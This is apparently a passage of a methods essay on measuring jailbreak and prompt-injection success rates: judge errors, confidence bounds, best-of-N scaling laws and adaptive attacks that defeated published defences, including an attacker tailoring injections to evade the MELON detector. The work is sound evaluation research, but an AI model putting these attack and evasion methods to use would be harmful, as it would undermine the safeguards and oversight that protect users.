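The formulas define a false positive by the threat model's success criteria, so they count an acceptable answer as a false positive even when the model fully complied. But a validation that asks people only whether the model complied will miss these cases. Evaluators have to check each goal before the test and remove it if a fully compliant answer would be acceptable. Sending the requests without any attack is also a useful check, because a high success rate then means either that the model is very unsafe or that many of the requests are harmless.

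### A scorer that misses successes

Sometimes the errors make the measured rate too low, so it is still a valid floor. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes attacks on shopping agents that use AP2, a protocol that lets an AI agent pay on a person's behalf. In one attack, the merchant adds a false statement to a product description, such as that the cheaper product has been discontinued and a more expensive one is its successor. The attack succeeds if the agent recommends the expensive one.

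Louck and colleagues wrote a program that looks for the recommendation itself rather than the product's name, because an agent that rejects the claim may still repeat the name. The program's verdicts differed from those of independent readers on 52 of 2,391 responses. In 51 of those, the readers counted a success that the program did not, mainly because the program relies on English vocabulary and some replies were in other languages.

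The scorer missed 51 successes and wrongly counted at most one, so it easily meets the condition for a floor. Its overall rate is about two percentage points too low, and Louck and colleagues rightly describe their rates as lower bounds. The margin varies because the misses are concentrated in replies that aren't in English. They also confirmed by hand the scores for their headline result, a 73.3% success rate against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

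The evaluators could score their two other attacks without interpreting any prose. One attack tries to make the agent fetch another customer's payment details, and they counted it as a success only if the log showed that the wallet had returned those details to the agent. The other tries to corrupt the purchase, so they checked the signed cart for items or prices that the shop had never displayed. When an attack's goal is an action, checking records like these leaves much less room for false positives than having a judge read a reply.

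A scorer that misses successes can still mislead people who forget that its rates are only floors. Gemini 2.5 Pro initially scored zero on the false-successor attack because the evaluators had limited replies to 300 tokens, which cut them off before the product's name. That zero was correct as a floor, but the rate was 61.9% with a higher limit.

### Chance

Even with a perfect judge, 12 successes out of 100 don't show that p is at least 12%. If p were 10%, an evaluator who drew 100 goals at random would see 12 or more successes in about 30% of studies. If p were 7%, this would happen in 4.7% of studies, and if p were 5%, in fewer than 1%.

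A lower confidence bound makes a rule of this. It is the smallest true rate that is still compatible with the observed count, where "compatible" means that a count at least this high would occur with some minimum probability α, usually 5%. For *x* successes on *n* goals, the one-sided exact bound *L*, named after Clopper and Pearson, solves

$$\sum_{i=x}^{n} \binom{n}{i} L^{i} (1-L)^{n-i} = \alpha.$$

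For 12 successes out of 100 and α = 5%, *L* is 7.1%. With no successes, *L* is zero. An evaluator who follows this procedure over many studies will state a floor above the true p in at most 5% of them. The bound is one-sided because a floor is wrong only if it is too high. The more common two-sided 95% interval allows for error in both directions, so it starts lower, at 6.4%.

The samples in published studies are often smaller than this. Beyer and colleagues cite evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts and complain that few papers report any uncertainty. They calculate that 75 successes out of 150 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 41.7% to 58.3%. PAIR's 4 successes out of 50 against Llama 2 give a one-sided floor of less than 3%.

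Judge error and chance have to be dealt with together. The 7.1% is a floor for the probability that the *judge* reports a success. Putting it into the earlier formula with an FPR of 5% gives

$$\frac{0.071 - 0.05}{1 - 0.05} \approx 0.02,$$

so about 2% remains of the original 12%. Even this takes the FPR as known. If the 5% comes from 100 labelled failures, five of which the judge wrongly passed, the true FPR could plausibly be as high as 10%, and then there is no floor left. Reading the 12 successes is better here too. If eight are genuine, the exact bound for 8 of 100 is about 4%, with no assumption about the judge.

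### Attempts are not goals

The exact bound assumes that the *n* outcomes are independent draws, but repeated attempts on one goal are not independent. Suppose an evaluator sends each of 10 goals to a deterministic target ten times and succeeds on one goal. The result is 10 successes in 100 attempts, for which the formula gives a floor of 5.5%. Because the target is deterministic, repeating a goal adds no information. The evaluator has observed one success on 10 goals, and the floor for that is 0.5%.

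On a target with some randomness, repeated attempts do add information, but mostly about the goals already in the sample. Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb for this. With *m* attempts per goal and a correlation ρ between the outcomes of two attempts on the same goal, *n* attempts are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten attempts per goal and a correlation of 0.5, 100 attempts are worth about 18. The simplest remedy is to record one outcome per goal, such as whether any of the ten attempts succeeded, and to use the number of goals as *n*. The result is then a floor for ASR@10 and not for a single attempt.

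Goals can resemble one another too. Three of the 50 requests that Nguyen and colleagues used are about hacking into government databases, and an attack that works on one will probably work on the others. The bound also assumes that the tested goals are a random sample from the stated population. Beyer and colleagues warn that the uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests, because real users' prompts may not resemble a benchmark's.

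### The best of fifty attacks

Suppose an evaluator tries 50 templates on the same 50 goals, and every template has a true success rate of 10%. On average, a template succeeds on five goals. Some will succeed on more by luck, and if their results are independent, the best will succeed on about ten. The evaluator then reports the best template's ASR as 20%, twice its true rate.

This bias is a general feature of maxima. Write p̂(a) for the measured rate of attack *a*, and suppose each one is correct on average. Then

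$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a \in A} \hat{p}(a)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{a \in A}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{p}(a)\big] = V(A).$$

The best measured rate in a collection is therefore, on average, at least as high as the worst case it is meant to bound. Chouldechova and colleagues list these as separate estimands, the best attack's performance on the goals used to find it and its performance on new goals. The GPTFuzzer paper reports the first of these for its best template.

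An ordinary confidence bound can still be too high because it doesn't account for the other 49 templates. For 10 successes out of 50, the exact lower bound is 11%, above the true 10%. A crude but valid correction is to divide α by the number of attacks tried. This lowers α from 5% to 0.1% and the bound to about 6%. The correction only works if the evaluator counts every attack, including those abandoned after a poor start, and a reader who sees only the best attack's result can't make it.

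Retesting on fresh goals is usually cleaner. The evaluator uses one set of goals to find the best template, fixes its wording, and runs it once on goals that played no part in the search. The new rate is an unbiased estimate of that template's success rate, however many others the evaluator tried first. Since the template belongs to A, a floor on its success rate is also a floor on V(A). In the example, the rate would probably fall back to about 10% on the retest. With 20 successes on 200 fresh goals, the exact lower bound is nearly 7%. The retest adds only 200 prompts to the 2,500 used in the search. The evaluator has to accept the result, because repeating the retest until the rate is high would bring the bias back.

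The bias from picking the best attack is largest when many attacks are about equally good and there are few goals. It shrinks if the attacks tend to succeed on the same goals, and it nearly disappears if one attack is far better than the rest. For the three PAIR variants that Maple and colleagues ran on 100 goals, picking the best would add about four percentage points if all three had the same true rate. The best variant had a measured rate of 69%, and dividing α by three to correct for the selection still leaves a floor of about 58%.

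Union coverage avoids this problem if the attacker planned from the start to try all 50 templates on every goal and keep whatever works. The evaluator then hasn't chosen anything after seeing the results, so the share of goals achieved is a fair estimate of that plan's success rate. However, the judge has 50 chances per goal to produce a false positive.

Researchers can also select for success by revising an attack's wording, without choosing from a list of attacks. Louck and colleagues refined the wording of their attacks over three rounds of 50 scenarios and reported the results of the last round. The attack on payment details succeeded in 32%, then 60%, then 90% of scenarios, with the same model and judge throughout. If the three wordings had been equally good, picking the best round would have raised the reported rate by about six points at most. Luck can't explain a rise this large,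 so the later wordings were better, though a fresh set of scenarios would give a more reliable figure for the last one.

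## How the rate grows with repeated attempts

An attacker whose prompt fails can try again. Most deployed models generate text partly at random, so the same request may fail four times and succeed on the fifth. ASR@k is the share of goals achieved within *k* attempts. A rate measured with one attempt per goal is therefore a lower bound on ASR@10 and ASR@1,000. It may be far below them, but evaluators can rarely run thousands of attempts on every goal to find out.

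### Estimating ASR@k

An evaluator who has made 100 attempts on each goal could estimate ASR@10 from the first ten and ignore the rest, but that wastes most of the data. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, solved the same problem for programming tests, where pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* generated programs is correct. Their estimator works for attacks too. If *c* of the *n* attempts on a goal succeeded, the estimate for that goal is

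$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* attempts, drawn at random without replacement from the *n*, all fail. Averaging the estimates over the goals gives an unbiased estimate of ASR@k whenever *n* is at least *k*.

Chen and colleagues show that substituting the observed share of successes on each goal, *c*/*n*, for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives consistently low estimates. Suppose an attack succeeds on a goal half the time, so the true chance of a success within two attempts is 75%, and the evaluator makes two attempts. Both fail a quarter of the time, one succeeds half the time, and both succeed a quarter of the time. Substituting *c*/*n* gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these cases, which averages 62.5%. The unbiased estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which averages 75%.

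*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two assumptions behind the estimator: the *n* attempts must be independent draws for the same problem, and *n* should be reasonably large relative to *k*. The formula can't be used if *n* is smaller than *k*. An evaluator with 100 attempts per goal can estimate ASR@50 but would have to extrapolate to ASR@1,000.

### Why one average probability misleads

The crudest extrapolation assumes that every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, whatever the goal, which gives an ASR@k of 1 − (1 − p)^k.

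Tests of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, show how the success rate grows with repeated attempts, though they don't describe current models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the security firm Gray Swan measured success after one, ten and a hundred attempts, using attacks that expert red teamers had devised in a public competition and that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%. If all the goals had been equally difficult, a 4.7% rate on one attempt would have risen to 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

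The prediction for ten attempts is only slightly too high, but the one for a hundred is much too high. By then the attacks have succeeded on the easy goals, and the remaining attempts go to goals that are much harder than average. In the extreme case where attacks always succeed on half the goals and never on the other half, the rate is 50% after one attempt and still 50% after a thousand, whereas the formula predicts almost 100% after a thousand.

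In general, writing *p<sub>g</sub>* for the chance of success on goal *g* in one attempt,

$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[(1-p_g)^k\big] \;\ge\; \big(1-\mathbb{E}_g[p_g]\big)^k.$$

The left side is the true share of goals that remain unachieved after *k* attempts, and the right side is the share that the formula predicts. Pooling the goals therefore overstates ASR@k, while using the shortcut with a separate estimate for each goal understates it. A pooled estimate of ASR@100 can easily be too high to serve as a lower bound.

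### Best-of-N and the power law

Researchers first saw jailbreak success grow in a regular pattern when they studied Best-of-N, an attack that sends randomly altered copies of a request until one works. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) ran it on 159 HarmBench requests and checked by hand the responses their judge flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when they sent each one once, unaltered. It complied with 41% when they sent up to 100 altered copies per request, and 78% when they sent up to 10,000.

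For many models, the results were close to a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}k) \approx a\,k^{-b}.$$

When the ASR is near 100%, the left side is roughly the share of goals that the attack hasn't yet achieved. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts reduces that share by the same factor. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the ASR at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. For models whose final ASR was high, the predictions were consistently too low.

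The pattern is puzzling because no single goal follows it. If each attempt on a goal has a 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 35% after ten attempts and 0.003% after a hundred. This decay is exponential, which is far faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed from the Best-of-N data that individual goals follow exponential curves. The power law appears only in the average across goals, and it comes from the very hard ones. After *k* attempts, the goals not yet achieved are mostly those whose chance per attempt is below about 1/*k*. If there are enough of these at every level of difficulty, the average failure rate falls slowly even though the rate for each goal falls exponentially.

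Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under some technical conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *b* exactly when the density of goals near *p* = 0, the hardest ones, is proportional to *p*<sup>*b*−1</sup>. This explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the original data. Best-of-N broke it on every request within the permitted attempts, so there was no tail of extremely hard goals, and the rate rose faster than any power law.

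If the distribution of difficulty determines the curve, an evaluator can estimate that distribution from a modest number of attempts and calculate the rest.

### SABER, step by step

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this idea into a method called SABER. It assumes that the success probabilities of the goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to

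$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}.$$

When α is below 1, many goals have probabilities close to zero. Near zero, the density has the shape that Schaeffer and colleagues require, with α as the exponent.

The evaluator begins by making *n* attempts on each goal and counting the successes, *c*. The next step is to find the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. For one goal, the probability of *c* successes is

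$$\Pr(c) = \binom{n}{c}\frac{B(c+\alpha,\; n-c+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where *B* is the beta function, and the fit multiplies these probabilities over all the goals. A simpler method would fit the distribution to the observed shares *c*/*n*. But a goal with no successes in 100 attempts may well have a true probability of 0.5%, and the simpler method would treat it as exactly zero.

Averaging (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution gives the share of goals that survive *k* attempts. For large *k* this comes to

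$$1-\text{ASR@}k \;\approx\; \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. So α sets the speed. A tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the surviving share by 10<sup>−α</sup>, and a larger α means faster growth in the success rate. (The paper has this backwards in one passage, where it associates a small α with rapid growth.)

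The version that worked best uses the measured ASR@n as an anchor and takes only α from the fit:

$$\text{ASR@}k \;\approx\; 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

This avoids relying on β, and if the Beta distribution is slightly wrong, at least the curve starts from the right place.

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. These values give an average success probability of 0.4/4.4, or about 9%.

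| Attempts per goal | ASR if difficulty follows Beta(0.4, 4) | ASR if every goal has the same 9.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | over 99.9% |

In this distribution, about 12% of goals have less than a one-in-1,000 chance of success per attempt, and most of these remain unachieved in the last row. The anchored formula reproduces that row from the one above. About 26% of goals remain unachieved after 100 attempts, and multiplying by 10<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about 0.4, gives 10.5%. Reaching a 95% success rate would take roughly 6,600 attempts per goal.

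To test the method on real attacks, Feng and colleagues combined three attacks, two target models and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench goals, which gave them an accurate ASR@1000. They then predicted ASR@1000 from a sample of 100 of those attempts per goal. The anchored estimator was wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average. The shortcut of using each goal's *c*/*n* as p in 1 − (1 − p)^k was wrong by 12.04 points, largely because it treats a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as one where no attempt will ever succeed.

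An average error below two points is impressive, though several of the true rates were so close to 100% that there was little room for a large error. The worst prediction was 82.5%, compared with a true rate of 88.6%. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, a tendency Feng and colleagues acknowledge. The number of goals matters as well as the number of attempts, because α describes how goals differ. With only 40 of the 159 goals, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

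Two attacks with different values of α can also switch rank as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues compared random text alterations like those in Best-of-N with ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write strings that weaken a target's refusals. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate on the first attempt, but the random alterations had overtaken it by 15 attempts and led by 93% to 75% at 1,000. The fitted α was 0.37 for the alterations and 0.16 for ADV-LLM, so ten times as many attempts cut the number of unachieved goals by more than half for the alterations and by less than a third for ADV-LLM. ADV-LLM seems to work very well on some goals and hardly at all on others, whereas random alterations have a small chance on most of them. An evaluator who used first-attempt success to decide which attack to run at length would have chosen ADV-LLM, the less successful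 of the two over many attempts.

### Forecasting the worst query

ASR@k for large *k* depends on the hardest goals. A developer about to release a model may worry more about the opposite end of the distribution, where a few unusual queries are far more likely than the rest to produce something dangerous. If one query in 100,000 is of this kind, a test with 1,000 queries will probably include none, but a service that handles millions of queries a day will receive some.

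Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst query will be. They begin with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is informative even when every sampled response is harmless, since a query with a 1% chance is more worrying than one with a 0.001% chance. Jones and colleagues then transform the probabilities into a score,

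$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises with *p*. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly along a straight line. So they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

In one set of experiments, Jones and colleagues studied how likely queries were to elicit instructions for making dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast this probability for the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the alternative is often a test that finds no successful attacks. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted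 a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones.

A large number of queries can also make a behaviour likely to occur, even when each query is very unlikely to produce it. If each of 200,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the probability that it occurs at least once is 86%.

Jones and colleagues assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that nobody changes them in response to the model's answers. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, so a forecast for billions of queries would extrapolate well beyond anything they checked.

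### When extrapolation fails

A measured ASR@100 is a lower bound on ASR@1,000 whatever the distribution of difficulty, provided it has passed the checks for judge errors and chance. An ASR@1,000 extrapolated from 100 attempts is a prediction and can be too high. Feng and colleagues give a confidence interval for the anchored estimator, but it covers only the uncertainty in α, treating the measured ASR@100 as exact and the Beta distribution as correct.

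Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues against using the Beta distribution. In Biroli's model, −log *p* is roughly normally distributed across goals, which makes *p* roughly log-normal. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely hard goals than a Beta distribution, so there is no fixed exponent, and growth speeds up as attempts accumulate. Biroli fitted both distributions to 100 altered versions of each of 400 requests, then predicted the share that would survive 10,000 versions. On two small Qwen models, the log-normal predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta predictions by about 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other.

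If Biroli is right, a Beta fit should leave too many goals standing at large *k*, which would explain why SABER's predictions tend to be too low. The evidence comes from small open models, and the main judge was poor. In a human audit, only 14% of the responses it had flagged on one of the Qwen models were harmful. The log-normal model also did better with a stricter judge, however, so the comparison probably doesn't depend on that. (Jones and colleagues' simpler method was also "log-normal", but they assumed that −log *p* was log-normal, which is a different distribution. They were also predicting the easiest queries, not the hardest goals.)

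The end of a measured curve can also mislead because, once an attack has broken all but the hardest goal in a test set, the curve describes only that goal and falls exponentially. Other researchers had reported a switch from a power law to exponential decay, and Biroli argues that it comes from the limited number of goals in their tests. With random subsets of the 400 requests, the switch came later as the subset grew. A forecast fitted to the last part of such a curve would mostly reflect which goal happened to be the hardest.

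Attempts that resend the same prompt are correlated, and they usually gain less than attempts that vary it. With 500 attempts per request on GPT-4o, Hughes and colleagues achieved 56% of their goals using altered copies, 22 times the rate from resending the original. Biroli's model separates the number of alterations from the number of responses to each one. Increasing either helps about equally at first, but for the two Qwen models, extra responses to the same alteration bring diminishing returns after roughly six to nine. A curve fitted to fresh alterations therefore can't reliably predict the success rate of an attacker who keeps resending one prompt.

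Rate limits and account bans can also stop an attacker long before 1,000 attempts, although someone with many accounts may still make that many. The developer may notice the attack and block it. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the curve predicts.

Finally, some goals may have a success probability of exactly zero, for instance because a filter blocks every possible version of the request. A Beta distribution doesn't allow for this, so it always predicts that the rate will approach 100%. Feng and colleagues suggest an extension in which a share π of the goals never falls:

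$$\text{ASR@}k \approx (1-\pi)\left(1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}\right).$$

The rate then levels off at 1 − π, where π is the fraction of goals for which the attack never succeeds. Estimating π is hard because 100 attempts will usually produce no successes both for these goals and for goals where the attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts.

The three published Opus 4.5 rates are consistent with very different success rates after 1,000 attempts. Suppose 63% of the goals had a 7.5% chance of success per attempt and the other 37% had none. The rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, within a percentage point of the published ones, and the rate after 1,000 attempts would still be 63%. Now suppose instead that 60% of the goals had a 7.8% chance per attempt and the other 40% had a chance of one in 1,250. The first three rates would be practically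 the same, but the rate after 1,000 attempts would be 82%. The measured 63% is a reasonable lower bound for 1,000 attempts in both cases, while 82% would be too high in the first.

### Does one success in many attempts count?

Some researchers object to counting a goal as achieved when only one of many attempts worked. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argue that published success rates are systematically inflated, since a prompt that worked once may fail when sent again. They propose counting a jailbreak only if all *k* evaluations find it harmful.

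The choice makes a large difference. If each attempt on a goal has a 30% chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 97%, but the probability that all ten succeed is 0.0006%. A 30% chance is realistic. When Hughes and colleagues sent previously successful text prompts again, the prompts worked only about 30% of the time.

An attacker who can retry and can recognise a success needs only one success. Monteuuis and colleagues accept in an appendix that counting any success is appropriate for an attacker who is satisfied with one. A Best-of-N rate of 78% within 10,000 attempts therefore does not overstate how often the whole procedure succeeds. It would be inflated only if read to mean that each prompt the procedure found works 78% of the time.

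The experiments by Monteuuis and colleagues mostly show how a judge's randomness can affect the measured success rate. The researchers tested Best-of-N, PAIR and two other attacks on open models, and had a judge evaluate each result up to ten times. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. For PAIR, it fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero. They conclude that the judge's randomness caused all of it, so the drop is no evidence that the attacks themselves succeeded by luck.

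This supports a narrower version of their complaint, since many attempts do inflate the measured rate when the judge is unreliable. Counting a response as a success only if the judge rates it harmful ten times out of ten removes most random false positives, but it also discards some genuine successes. A judge that recognises a harmful response 95% of the time would rate it harmful ten times in a row only 60% of the time. That loss is acceptable when the rate is meant as a lower bound. Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes its verdicts consistent but doesn't make them correct, since it may repeat the same mistake every time.

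For some attackers, one success in many attempts isn't enough. A novice who asks for a chemical procedure and receives ten different answers may be unable to tell which one works. Someone who plants an instruction in an email may get only one chance before the recipient becomes suspicious, so the relevant rate is ASR@1. If an attacker publishes a prompt, most people who copy it may try it only once. The relevant rate for them is the success rate of that particular prompt, which an evaluator has to measure by resending it.

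## How much stronger attacks raise the rate

Retrying an attack raises its success rate, but switching to a better attack can raise it much further. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested prompt injections on an agent running on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published the results in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025. CAISI used the AgentDojo benchmark, in which the agent encounters the injection while working on an ordinary task. The benchmark's strongest attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this particular model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time.

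The red teamers developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks and measured success on the others, so a lucky choice of attack can't explain the difference. Retries can't explain it either, because AgentDojo counts one attempt per scenario. The new attacks were written for the benchmark's office environment but also worked in its travel, banking and Slack environments. The 11% was therefore a valid lower bound, but the worst case was at least about 70 percentage points higher. The upgraded model had resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor, so an evaluator who ran only those attacks would have seen the improvement and missed the remaining weakness.

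### Broken defences for image classifiers

Researchers studying image classifiers ran into this problem years earlier. An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that a person hardly notices, but enough to make the classifier give the wrong answer. The usual attack uses the gradient to compute which small pixel changes would most increase the classifier's error, makes those changes, and repeats.

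Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless, for example by adding a processing step that has no derivative or by altering the input at random. The standard attack uses the gradient to find which changes to an image will mislead the model, so it fails against these defences even though misleading images still exist. Athalye and colleagues substituted an approximate gradient, or averaged over the randomness, and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially. Adapted attacks don't always succeed, though. Theirs had some success against adversarial training, which trains the model on attacks so that it learns to withstand them, but not enough to refute its inventors' claims.

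Researchers then began testing their defences with adaptive attacks, but these tests could miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around 13 defences that their developers had already tested this way. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

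*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, an automated test that runs four fixed attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. It therefore measures union coverage. Some of the attacks fail badly on some classifiers, but in Croce and Hein's tests at least one always worked well. Attacks with similar success rates also often succeeded on different images. AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a leaderboard of more than 120 defences. However, *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the leaderboard also shows each defence's best known accuracy beside its AutoAttack accuracy, which allows for tailored attacks that do better.

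### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues argue that language model researchers have forgotten these lessons. They complain that most researchers who propose defences test them on a fixed set of old attack prompts or briefly run a standard search algorithm. In a paper released in October 2025 and later presented at USENIX Security, they attacked 12 published defences with stronger methods.

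Three of the defences change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters, separate models that look for signs of an attack. The other two depend on information that the attacker supposedly lacks. One of them, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON flags an injection, because the action probably came from the untrusted material.

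The attacks come from four families, which all repeat the same loop: propose a prompt, score the result, keep the best candidates and revise them. The gradient attack uses the model's weights, as GCG does. In the reinforcement-learning attack, an attacking model learns to write successful prompts by practising on the target. The search attack keeps a pool of promising prompts and asks a language model for variations on them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. For the fourth family, human red teaming, Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They tested each defence only with the methods they expected to work best on it.

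Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero, but the new attacks exceeded 90% against most of the defences. Reinforcement learning reached 98% against RPO, which adds optimised text to the prompt, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist jailbreaks. The search attack reached 96% against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injected instructions, compared with 2% in its developers' own test.

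The 2% and the 96% come from different sets of scenarios, but the gap is almost as large when both attacks are compared on the same set. On the 80 AgentDojo scenarios that Nasr and colleagues used, the benchmark's fixed template succeeded against MetaSecAlign 5% of the time. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, so false positives are unlikely to have inflated the 96% much. With 80 scenarios, the one-sided lower confidence bound for the 96% is about 91%.

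Success rates on these scenarios for two of the four models they tested are below.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
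| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden dummy task) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed template scored zero against GPT-5 Mini with or without a defence. Across all 32 combinations of the four models and eight rows, it scored zero on 12. The search attack succeeded at rates of 47% to 89% on those 12, so a zero from the template did not indicate how vulnerable a system was. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defence.

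The attacker's knowledge of the defence also affected the rate. In one experiment against MELON, the search attack reached 76% without any information about how MELON works. Nasr and colleagues then gave the attacking model full knowledge of the MELON paper and its implementation. The model quickly found injections that took effect only in the real run, and the rate rose to 95%. The 76% therefore understated the vulnerability of a defence whose design is public.

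### People against automated attacks

Automated attacks easily beat people on image classifiers, but people did better on language models in the studies from 2024 and 2025 that compared the two. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. Text consists of separate symbols, so an attacker can't improve it by gradual changes, as they can with a pixel's brightness. No formula measures how harmful an answer is, so an algorithm has no clear quantity to maximise. A jailbreak can also be any text, whereas the image attacks had to stay close to a given picture.

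In Nasr and colleagues' study, the search attack and the human competition both covered 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. The search's results varied a lot from run to run, so more runs would probably have helped. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search did better than the other two people.

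A fair comparison matters for deciding whether people or algorithms are better attackers, but it doesn't affect the lower bound. For an attacker who can call on hundreds of people, the lower bound on these scenarios is 100%, so the 69% from the algorithmic search understated vulnerability by 31 points.

A year earlier, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared experienced red teamers with six automated attacks on 240 HarmBench requests. Each automated attack had to succeed with a single message. The red teamers could hold a conversation through a chat window, for at most 30 minutes each and without access to the model's internals. Up to three of them could try each request. A success had to pass human review and then a language-model judge, which rejected some that the reviewers had accepted.

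Against a defence called RR, the best of six automated attacks succeeded on 5.4% of requests, and at least one of the six succeeded on 8.3%. Human attackers succeeded on 51.7%. RR is the technique behind Circuit Breakers, against which Nasr and colleagues later reached 100%, also on HarmBench requests. The two teams' set-ups may have differed in other ways, but the estimated vulnerability of the same defence rose from about 5% to 100% as the attacks improved. The 8.3% is an upper bound only for those six attacks as Li and colleagues ran them, although they describe it as an upper bound on automated attacks.

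Human ingenuity may not explain the whole difference. About 92% of the people's successes took more than one turn, and the automated attacks were limited to one. This is one reason Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison. An automated attack that could hold a conversation might have closed part of the gap.

### What makes the gap large

A test with old attacks is least informative when the developer has already trained the model to resist them. For example, Nasr and colleagues tested both Llama 3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign, a retrained version of it. The retraining cut the fixed template's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the search attack's rate fell only from 100% to 96%. It did make the attacker work somewhat harder, raising the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37.

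Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker can learn from earlier attempts. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built a benchmark of 21 scenarios, such as an assistant for a scientific conference that must not accept a paper because of forged review scores. One language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees its earlier attempts, the defender's answers and feedback from the scoring program, while the defender starts each round with no memory of the previous ones. On three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues also ran attackers that couldn't see earlier rounds. These attackers succeeded in none of 36 contests, compared with 13 of 36 for attackers with feedback. The sample is small, but chance would very rarely produce such a difference. Both groups had the same 15 attempts, so the gain came from learning from earlier rounds.

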